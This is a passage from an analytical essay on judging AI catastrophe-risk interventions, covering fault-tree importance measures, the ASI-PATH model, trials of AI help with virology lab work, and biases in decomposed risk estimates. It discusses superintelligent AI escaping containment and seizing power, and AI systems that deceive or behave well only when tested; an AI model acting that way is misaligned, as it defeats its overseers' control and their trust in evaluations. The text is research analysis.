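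An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability, given that the harm has occurred, that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred. Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. A chain has one cut set containing every step, so every step scores 100%. In the example of separate routes, misuse scores 81% and accidents 20%. (The scores add up to slightly more than 100% because both can happen together.) Multiplying an event's score by the proportion by which a measure reduces its probability gives roughly the proportional fall in total risk, so halving the probability of misuse lowers total risk by about 40%. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore suits an evaluator who knows a measure's effect on an event as a proportion, while Birnbaum importance suits one who knows it in percentage points.

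An evaluator also has to separate the value of improving a safeguard from the value of having it. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the American nuclear regulator, defined a measure for each. Risk reduction worth, which helps engineers choose what to improve, is usually defined as the present risk divided by the risk if the safeguard were perfect. Risk achievement worth, which helps them decide what to keep reliable, is usually defined as the risk if the safeguard failed completely, divided by the present risk.

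Perfecting a safeguard can change the total risk far less than removing it would. Suppose a catastrophe could happen by two routes. The first has no safeguard and a 1% chance of causing it. The second would have a 10% chance, but a filter blocks 99.9% of that risk. A perfect filter would lower the total only from about 1.01% to 1%, while removing the filter would raise it to 10.9%, nearly eleven times its current level. The filter therefore prevents most of the risk that would exist without it, but an evaluator who looked only at where the remaining risk comes from might recommend dropping it to save money.

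Engineers have found limits to these scores even for reactors, whose parts they know well. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the American regulator that it is best to calculate how a decision affects the total risk. It accepted importance measures where that is difficult, but warned that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. It also found the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, engineers put a component in the highest category if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.5% and its risk achievement worth was above 2, but in other applications they used different numbers. Nobody knew how the cut-offs related to the risk of damage to the reactor core.

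Of the committee's warnings, the most serious for AI is that gaps in a risk model distort the scores. Its examples were incomplete treatments of fires and human performance. In the separate-routes example, adding the overlooked takeover route would cut the Fussell-Vesely importance of misuse from 81% to 41%, although nothing about misuse would have changed.

### A real fault tree with uncertain gates

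Researchers who build fault trees for AI catastrophes find it hard to decide how events combine (the tree's gates) and to estimate their probabilities. Barrett and Baum's 2017 model, ASI-PATH, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. A catastrophe requires the ASI to gain enough power to dominate the world AND to use that power unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions.

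| The ASI gains enough power | The ASI uses its power unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence. | People fail to give the AI safe goals. |
| People create a seed AI. | The AI does not make its own goals safe. |
| Containment fails. | Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely. |

All six conditions are necessary, so the top of the tree is a simple chain. Halving the probability of any one condition therefore halves the risk of this kind of catastrophe, whatever the individual probabilities are.

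The model's five interventions are review boards for risky projects, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. They act further down in the model, where the structure is more complicated. Barrett and Baum draw separate arrows from review boards to each way of creating a seed AI, because the boards may work better on some than on others. For example, boards might be good at stopping AI based partly on the human brain, which could require large dedicated projects, but bad at stopping AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet. If boards prevented 80% of the brain-based projects and 10% of everything else, they could lower the chance of a seed AI by roughly 10% to 80%, depending on which projects were most likely to succeed.

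Safety research has 30 arrows in Barrett and Baum's diagram, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five types of failure and two periods in which the failure could happen. Barrett and Baum didn't estimate any of the effects these arrows represent. The diagram can therefore show whether a research programme has a way to lower the risk, but not whether it would lower it more than a review board would.

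Even the chain at the top depends on which routes to ASI the model includes. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), presents a simpler tree in which people can also build an ASI directly, without a self-improving seed AI. Halving the chance of a seed AI then no longer halves the total risk, and the evaluator needs to know how likely the direct route is.

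ASI-PATH also has two gates that Barrett and Baum label "AND/OR?" because they couldn't tell which applies. Both concern attempts to give the AI safe goals. The first covers four types of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI before launching it, such as making its goals stable or leaving it open to further training. Barrett and Baum did not know whether any one of these would be enough or all four would be necessary. The second covers both these built-in measures and measures taken later, while the AI is improving itself, and they did not know whether developers have to succeed at both stages or only at one.

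Suppose each of the four built-in measures fails 20% of the time, the later measures as a group also fail 20% of the time, and all these failures are independent. Each row of the table shows one possible combination of gates.

| Built-in measures | Stages | Chance of unsafe goals | After halving the failure rate of one built-in measure | After halving the failure rate of the later measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
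| Any one is enough | Either is enough | 0.032% | 0.016% | 0.016% |
| Any one is enough | Both are necessary | 20.1% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| All four are necessary | Either is enough | 11.8% | 10.8% | 5.9% |
| All four are necessary | Both are necessary | 67.2% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Average of the four rows | | 24.8% | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The chance of unsafe goals varies about two-thousandfold across the rows, even though every measure is equally reliable in every row. Better estimates of the failure rates wouldn't reduce this variation much. The ranking is more stable, because improving the later measures does at least as much good as improving a built-in one in all four rows. An evaluator could therefore choose between them without deciding which gates are right. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination a probability, and the last row uses equal probabilities.

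The ranking depends on the invented failure rates. Barrett and Baum point out that if the AI improved itself very fast, people might have no chance to act during the process. Money spent on the later measures would then be wasted, and developers would have only the built-in ones.

OR and AND gates are easy to confuse in ordinary prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting ASI fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. If each defence failed independently 20% of the time, the "or" version would give a failure rate of 36% and the "and" version 4%. Evaluators therefore have good reason to draw the gates, even if they don't intend to put numbers on them.

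### Measures that also raise part of the risk

In a fault tree with only AND and OR gates, a measure that lowers the probability of one event without affecting the others can't raise the total risk, but a measure with side effects can. For example, if a measure cuts the probability of one step in a chain by 30% and raises the probability of another by 50%, the risk rises by 5%, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

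In general, reducing one step by a fraction r increases the total risk if another step rises by more than r ÷ (1 − r), which is about 43% for a 30% reduction. The other steps don't affect this threshold. The evaluator has to compare the two effects, but doesn't need to know the total risk or have a complete model.

Confining an AI, for example, makes one condition of ASI-PATH less likely but may make another more likely. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) point out in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* that disconnecting an AI from the outside world makes containment less likely to fail. But it may also limit what the AI can learn about human values, which would make people less likely to succeed in giving it safe goals.

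Baum and colleagues also estimated probabilities for three of the six conditions, and set the other three to 100% for convenience. They based their estimates on the arguments of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on superintelligence who disagree about how hard it is to notice and correct an AI's bad goals.

| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 |
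| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 51% | 10% |

These numbers are illustrations by Baum and colleagues, who warn that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied them. The numbers still help show when confinement could backfire, because a probability can't rise above 100%. In the numbers for Bostrom, the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals is already 90%, so it can rise by at most a ninth. Confinement that makes containment failure more than 10% less likely must then lower the risk, however much it interferes with learning. In the numbers for Goertzel, the same chance could rise from 40% to 100%, so confinement is guaranteed to lower the risk only if it makes containment failure more than 60% less likely.

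This fits the two writers' recommendations, since Bostrom favours strong confinement and Goertzel prefers an open project in which the AI interacts with many people. Baum and colleagues suggest that each emphasises a different condition. But Bostrom and Goertzel could agree completely about how confinement affects learning and still disagree about whether it is worth the danger, because they start from different estimates of the risk of unsafe goals. Baum and colleagues say that an evaluator deciding how strong confinement should be would have to know how both probabilities change with its strength, and they leave that estimate to others.

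When an intervention lowers the risk from one route and raises it from another, whether total risk rises or falls depends on how large each route is. Suppose a measure cuts the risk from one route by 30% and raises the risk from another by 50%. If it cuts the 4% misuse risk and raises the 1% accident risk, total risk falls from 4.96% to about 4.3%. If it instead cuts the accident risk and raises the misuse risk, total risk rises to about 6.7%.

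Drawing a diagram doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the side effect. Barrett and Baum mention in their text that enhanced humans might create unsafe ASI, but in the diagram they connect human enhancement only to the limits on slow self-improvement, where it helps. They say the arrows are illustrative and incomplete, but a reader who relied on the diagram alone would conclude that human enhancement can only lower the risk.

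The table shows what an evaluator has to know in each of these cases, assuming the measure leaves the rest of the risk unchanged. "Size" means how much the measure changes the total risk, in percentage points.

| Structure | To know the direction | To rank measures | To know the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain, where the measure changes one step | Whether it lowers that step | The proportional cuts, or the cuts in points and the probabilities of the steps they affect | The proportional cut and the total risk |
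| Separate, unlikely routes, where the measure changes one route | Whether it lowers that route | The proportional cuts and the relative sizes of the routes, or only the cuts in points | The proportional cut and the probability of that route |
| Several safeguards against the same harm | Whether it makes a safeguard fail less often | Usually whether one safeguard is enough, how often each fails, and how often they fail together | The same, and how often dangerous cases arise |
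| A chain, where the measure lowers one step and raises another | Both proportional changes | Both proportional changes for each measure | Both proportional changes and the total risk |
| Separate routes, where the measure lowers one and raises another | Both proportional changes and the relative sizes of the routes | The same for each measure | Both proportional changes and the probability of each route |
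| A tree whose gates could be AND or OR | Whether it lowers every part that it affects | The result under each possible gate | The result under each gate and how likely each gate is; otherwise only a range |

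## Whether an effect measured in a test carries through to the risk itself

To work out how a measure affects a chain or a fault tree, an evaluator has to know how much it changes the step it acts on. Experiments are the most trusted source of such figures. But doctors can learn from a randomised trial that a drug saves lives before anyone knows how it works. If a trial could show the same for an AI safeguard, evaluators would not need a causal model.

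### Why randomised trials need no theory

In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who gets a treatment, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, split the result into two parts:

difference between the averages = average effect of the treatment + imbalance in other causes.

The imbalance is the difference in outcomes between the groups that would exist even without the treatment, for example because the people in one group are younger. Researchers who know the other causes of the outcome can match the groups on them. Random assignment makes the imbalance zero on average over many repetitions of the trial, even for causes nobody has thought of. In the invented example of the screening law, assigning the law by coin toss would break the link between alarm and the law, as the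 "do" operator does in a causal model.

The imbalance can still be large in any single trial, although it tends to shrink as the groups grow. Trials also measure only average effects, since subtracting one median from another can mislead, as it did with the hypothetical panel of three judges.

Researchers can't use this method on AI catastrophes because they can't count enough of them. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and even epidemics are too rare. If AI safeguards and DNA screening cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the 2025 forecasts, researchers would need about 1,800 years with the measures and 1,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Assigning the measures to some countries and not others would hardly help, because an epidemic that starts in one country spreads to the rest.

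Researchers therefore measure intermediate outcomes, which come between the intervention and the harm. For the risk that AI helps someone cause an epidemic, one such outcome is whether a beginner can do the laboratory work.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who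 judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial also works as a test of a safeguard that nobody can get around, because it compared people using AI models without safety filters with people who had no AI. In mid-2025, such a safeguard would have made no detectable difference to how many beginners completed the core tasks.

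This is weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and one or two gifted people in either group could have changed the comparison. Other measurements favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

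The trial also showed the weakness of another intermediate outcome, the test score. Participants could use OpenAI's o3. According to the 2025 forecasts, its score on the Virology Capabilities Test should have raised the risk of an epidemic fivefold. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner often can't. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

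### From the laboratory to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of 77 forecasters, which ran alongside the trial, shows how people infer risk from a laboratory result. Parry and colleagues first asked them to predict the result. The median respondent expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The virologists among them were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%.

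Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the true figures. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold improvement. In that scenario, their median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

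In a simple chain, the risk would also have risen fivefold, to 1.5%. Perhaps the respondents thought of beginners as one route among several. If a share s of the 0.3% rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays the same, then

0.3% × (1 − s + 5s) = 0.7%,

and s is about one-third. The other two-thirds would come from sources that beginners' skills don't affect, such as laboratory accidents, which the question also covered. When respondents imagined a success rate of 50%, ten times the 5%, their median was 1.3%. That gives a share of about 37%, so the explanation fits both answers.

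A different explanation also fits them. The respondents may have attributed all of the risk to beginners, but expected the people who succeed only with an AI's help to fail more often at the later steps. Someone deciding whether to pay for safer laboratories would want to know which explanation is right, since preventing accidents removes part of the risk only under the first. The trial contains no information about this. Parry and colleagues say that applying its results to biosecurity requires judgements about factors outside its scope, including how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and whether the virus would spread.

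Some of the 30 people who didn't change their estimate may have thought that beginners contribute little to the risk, and others that the trial was too small to learn from. As a group, the respondents lowered their forecasts of whether beginners could make a virus from start to finish much more than they lowered their forecasts of an outbreak.

A convincing finding of no effect would be easier to carry through to the risk itself. If AI doesn't help with a step that every attacker must complete, it doesn't raise the risk through that step, however likely the other steps are. But it could still help with steps that Active Site left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it might encourage more people to try.

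### Carrying a result to a new setting

Medicine and economics have the same difficulty in a milder form. According to Deaton and Cartwright, a treatment usually works only when certain other conditions, which they call support factors, are present. For example, programmes that pay poor parents to send their children to school need schools that are close enough and have enough teachers. In one collection of 29 estimates, the effect of such payments on attendance ranges from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Each estimate could be correct for the place it came from. A trial gives the right average for another population only if the support factors have the same average effect there.

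Repeating a trial doesn't solve the problem if the repetitions share a condition that will later change. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns to expect food whenever the farmer appears. On Christmas morning, the farmer wrings its neck instead. A randomised trial before Christmas would have supported the chicken's conclusion, but the chicken still wouldn't have understood why the farmer was feeding it.

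Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out mathematically when a result can travel. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can reweight the results:

effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age).

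Suppose the researchers had recorded language skills instead of age, and these differed between the cities. The result from Los Angeles needs no adjustment if New Yorkers are no older but learn languages sooner, but it may need a large one if their language skills differ because they are older. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ, which no statistical analysis of those data can show.

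Pearl and Bareinboim put this knowledge into a causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. If researchers have to mark every mechanism, they can't apply any result from one setting to the other. The diagram doesn't need numbers, so it requires much less than SaferAI's programme of quantified models. Deaton and Cartwright still see a drawback, because trials were attractive for requiring no knowledge of causal structure, and this method requires it again. But they think the drawback is unavoidable, because using a trial's results elsewhere always means thinking about how things work.

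Some questions don't require applying a result to a new setting. A trial can refute a general claim or show that a treatment works for someone. A company that wants to know whether its filter stopped last month's testers can count how many it stopped, without drawing a causal diagram.

In the Los Angeles example, researchers measured the outcome they care about, but in the wrong city. Active Site measured a different outcome from the one that matters for catastrophic risk, and nobody has measured how AI affects the frequency of epidemics in any setting. An evaluator of AI safeguards is therefore missing more information than these mathematical methods were designed to handle.

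### Evidence of a difference and evidence of a mechanism

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, propose that causal claims in medicine should normally require both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that links the two. If this standard is right, a trial is not enough by itself.

*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), a book chapter, argues against Russo and Williamson's standard with two cases from the nineteenth century. John Snow traced cholera to the water supply, and Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors in Vienna could prevent deaths from childbed fever by disinfecting their hands. Both men had strong evidence but mistaken ideas about the mechanism. Many of their contemporaries rejected the findings because the findings lacked a plausible mechanism, and patients died as a result. The chapter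 concludes that discovering mechanisms is "a good goal, but a lousy method". If nobody had ever discovered germs, doctors who followed the standard would have kept doubting Semmelweis, however many lives disinfection saved.

This is a strong objection to requiring a known mechanism before accepting that a measure worked in the group tested. It is a weaker objection to requiring one before applying the result elsewhere, and the chapter acknowledges that generalising is typically safer when the mechanism is known.

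Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, narrow the dispute by distinguishing evidence that some mechanism exists from evidence of how it works. An ordinary trial can indirectly provide the first kind. They also classify a trial that measures an intermediate outcome as a study of the mechanism. By that definition, Active Site's trial is evidence about the mechanism by which AI might cause an epidemic.

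Semmelweis could count deaths in two wards but could not explain them, whereas evaluators of AI risk can describe and partly test a mechanism but can't count catastrophes. Some critics would accept good evidence of a difference in outcomes without a mechanism, but evaluators don't have that evidence. They can only reason from mechanisms, an approach with a poor record in medicine.

### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

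People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect those drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 75% whose extra beats subsided to stay on a drug or take a placebo.

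After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) taking matching placebos. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs had improved the intermediate outcome in every patient who entered the comparison, yet they more than doubled the death rate. Other intermediate outcomes did not reveal the danger either. In the final analysis, published in 1991, non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, and the investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

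The doctors had a causal model, a short chain from drug to extra beats to death, though advocates of explicit models could still use the case as a warning against trusting proxies. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* treats the case as a failure of sensible reasoning about mechanisms. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* gives another example, which it takes from the philosopher Miriam Solomon. Doctors expected oestrogen to prevent deaths from heart disease by lowering fats in the blood, but it did not prevent them.

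The chain for the heart drugs left out an arrow from the drugs to death that bypassed the extra beats. Drawing the chain would not have shown that the arrow existed, although it might have prompted someone to ask whether it did. A trial revealed the harm by counting deaths, without a theory of how the drugs might cause them.

The philosopher Holman disputes the usual lesson drawn from this episode, that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, he blames drug companies' financial influence over the research, which would make the episode a poor test of either kind of evidence. His explanation gives AI evaluators reason to worry too, because AI companies run many of the tests of their own products.

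Nobody can run the AI equivalent of the trial that counted deaths, so if a safeguard improved every test score but raised the risk through a side effect, researchers might never find out.

### Training away measured failures

Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies almost entirely on intermediate outcomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, seeking power, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents trained a small open model for about half an hour, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks, and repeated the process for up to two days.

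Chen and colleagues then ran harder tests. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the misbehaviour in longer simulated conversations.

In one way, this is a better test of cause and effect than a medical trial, because researchers can copy an AI model, train one copy and leave the other alone. Doctors have to compare groups of patients, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The training almost certainly improved the models' behaviour in these tests, but whether it would lower the risk of a catastrophe depends on several further conditions.

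An effect on misbehaviour carries through to the risk of catastrophe only if the misbehaviour could help cause one. Deception plausibly could, because an AI system that meant to seize power would have to hide its aims. But the experiment measured whether a small model under pressure would state something it knew to be false, and a much more capable system might deceive people for other reasons and in other ways. Some of the other failures, such as making claims that a source doesn't support, have an even weaker link to catastrophe.

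Better scores also have to reflect better behaviour outside the tests. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol. Once researchers show that it predicts heart disease, companies look for ways to lower it directly, and it may then no longer predict heart disease in the same way. Chen and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem. Improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not generalise, so they used several. When they pushed the agents towards more original methods for reducing sycophancy, the benchmark scores were at least as good as before, but the models did worse in simulated conversations. An AI system that recognises tests could also behave well only during them. In their work with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being evaluated, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

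The improvement has to carry over to the most powerful systems, and it has to last. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on this data, the Opus model's score in the simulated conversations rose to 65%. This is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

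In the same experiment, the benefit of the automated method depends on what it is compared with. It greatly improved the model's behaviour compared with no further training. But the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%, so the method saved effort without producing a safer model than the company would have made anyway. It could still lower the risk if researchers spent the time they saved on harder problems, but an evaluator would have to justify that further step.

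Finally, unmeasured failures must not cancel the gain. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Those failures may matter most for catastrophic risk, because developers have the best chance of fixing the ones they can see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on harder problems could contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which would leave developers confident that an unsafe system was safe.

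Some invented numbers show how much these conditions can matter. Suppose a method halves deception in tests, compared with a company's usual training. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it works on the most capable systems and, if so, a 60% chance that the effect survives later training. Suppose also that deception of the kind the tests detect accounts for 30% of the risk. The expected reduction in total risk is then

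0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 7.2%.

If the good test results also made developers 8% more likely to deploy a dangerous system, the whole benefit would disappear, since 0.928 × 1.08 is slightly more than 1.

Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements, for example by putting an improved model through months of further training and then repeating the tests. But they can't learn from experiments on a model what share of the risk comes from deception, or how developers will respond to a good score.

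## Whether breaking a risk into parts improves judgement

Experiments can't supply every figure an evaluator needs, so people have to estimate the rest. Advocates of explicit models expect people to estimate better when they consider a risk one step at a time. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s and found that people's estimates change with how the risk is divided.

### What people miss in a fault tree

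*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, in which the researchers showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The students divided 100 failures among the branches. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

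The removed causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by the share they had received in the full tree.

| | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
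| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree moved only about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and those who saw the second moved about 28%. Both groups assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

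Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also underestimated the problems missing from the tree. Those who saw the first pruned tree put "all other problems" at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into that category, but the two groups combined had only 29 mechanics.

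In a second study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also gave a lower estimate of the total chance that a car would fail to start. If the same happens with AI, people who use an incomplete risk model will underestimate the total risk and overestimate the share that comes from the listed routes. An evaluator would then overrate measures that act on those routes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may file a missing cause under a branch that remains (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Asking experts to list their own routes to a catastrophe before they see the model would help with availability, while defining the branches more clearly would help with ambiguity.

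The experiment is good evidence that people rely too much on a fault tree they are given. It is weaker evidence against using fault trees, because the researchers did not compare people who had a tree with people who had none. People who judge a risk directly may overlook the same causes.

### How the description of an event changes its probability

Breaking a risk into parts can distort judgement even when the list of parts is complete. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative tends to lower it. For example, people think death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are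 the same.

To rule out the possibility that people take the list as a hint from the researcher, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. That digit couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford University made the same kind of error about an imaginary emergency patient.

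Unpacking can also lower the judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference, while listing unusual ones lowered it. Students in a related experiment thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from "a natural cause", presumably because asthma and flu brought few deaths to mind.

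Giving a probability for each example can have a similar effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that carried it, and others saw the list with a probability for each flea, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Across the experiments, people who saw the separate probabilities judged the outcome less likely, even though they had also seen the total. Karmarkar and Kupor think people partly average the small numbers instead of adding them, but some participants may have misread the 8% as a share of the 58%. Participants answered on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so the experiment measured an impression more than a numerical estimate.

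A computer that adds up the routes in a risk model won't average them by mistake, but if people overstate each of ten routes, as the participants with the phone numbers did, the total will be too high. Direct forecasts have a related problem, because a survey question that lists misuse, accidents and takeover might get a different answer from one that asks only about "an AI catastrophe".

An estimate of an intervention's effect compares the risk with and without it, so some of this error cancels out if the questions about the two cases describe the harm in the same words.

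### When multiplying estimates helps

The psychologist Donald MacGregor and colleagues studied whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by estimating its parts and combining them. This method improved accuracy mainly for quantities about which people were very uncertain.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose people's direct guesses at a quantity are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but they can divide it into four parts and estimate each to within a factor of two. If the four errors are unrelated, they will tend to partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√4, or four, instead of ten. If the direct guesses were wrong by only a factor of two, dividing the quantity this way would make the estimate worse.

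The probability of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain, which favours breaking it into parts, but this helps only if the errors in the parts are unrelated and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. If all four parts are too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 16, which is worse than the direct guess. Someone who is too pessimistic about whether developers can control AI may well be too pessimistic about whether governments would respond in time. The second condition is plausible for the number of trained virologists in the world, but less so for several of Carlsmith's premises, which concern events as unfamiliar as the catastrophe itself.

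### Lists of what must go wrong and what must go right

Breaking a risk into a chain of premises can lead to an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

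One surprising result doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, but the method behind it can make estimates too low. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the probability for the sixth should be well above 50%. People often fail to make this adjustment. They may also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, or forget that the event could happen without passing through every stage. These errors compound, so lowering each of six probabilities from 90% to 80% cuts the overall estimate from 53% to 26%.

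Carlsmith's chain avoids some of this. Carlsmith estimated each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, gave one premise 95%, and added a little probability for catastrophes that skip a premise. It is hard to check whether the later premises' probabilities are high enough, because that requires imagining a world in which the earlier premises have already come true.

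Lists of what must go right face the opposite charge, that they overstate risk. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that people will avoid a catastrophe only if several things all happen. If six things must happen and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. At 90% each, it is 47%. Reluctance to assign high probabilities therefore raises the estimated risk here, whereas it lowers the estimate in Carlsmith's chain. Critics also object that people have survived earlier dangers by coping imperfectly, without completing any such list.

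People don't give matching answers to opposite questions, even though in principle the wording should make no difference. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that someone could restate each of Carlsmith's premises as its opposite, subtract each probability from one, and get the same overall probability. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which one group estimated how many of 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it. The average answer was about 13,000, not far from the true figure of 16,250. Another group estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and their answers worked out at only 131 deaths per 100,000, about a hundredth as many.

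An evaluator could use this as a check by asking the same experts for both lists and investigating any large difference between the totals. But the two lists can reflect different beliefs about the world. Soares's list makes sense if many developers could each cause a catastrophe and nobody stops them by default, while Carlsmith's makes more sense if people have many ways to respond and disaster requires all of them to fail.

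### Why uncertainty lowers the median

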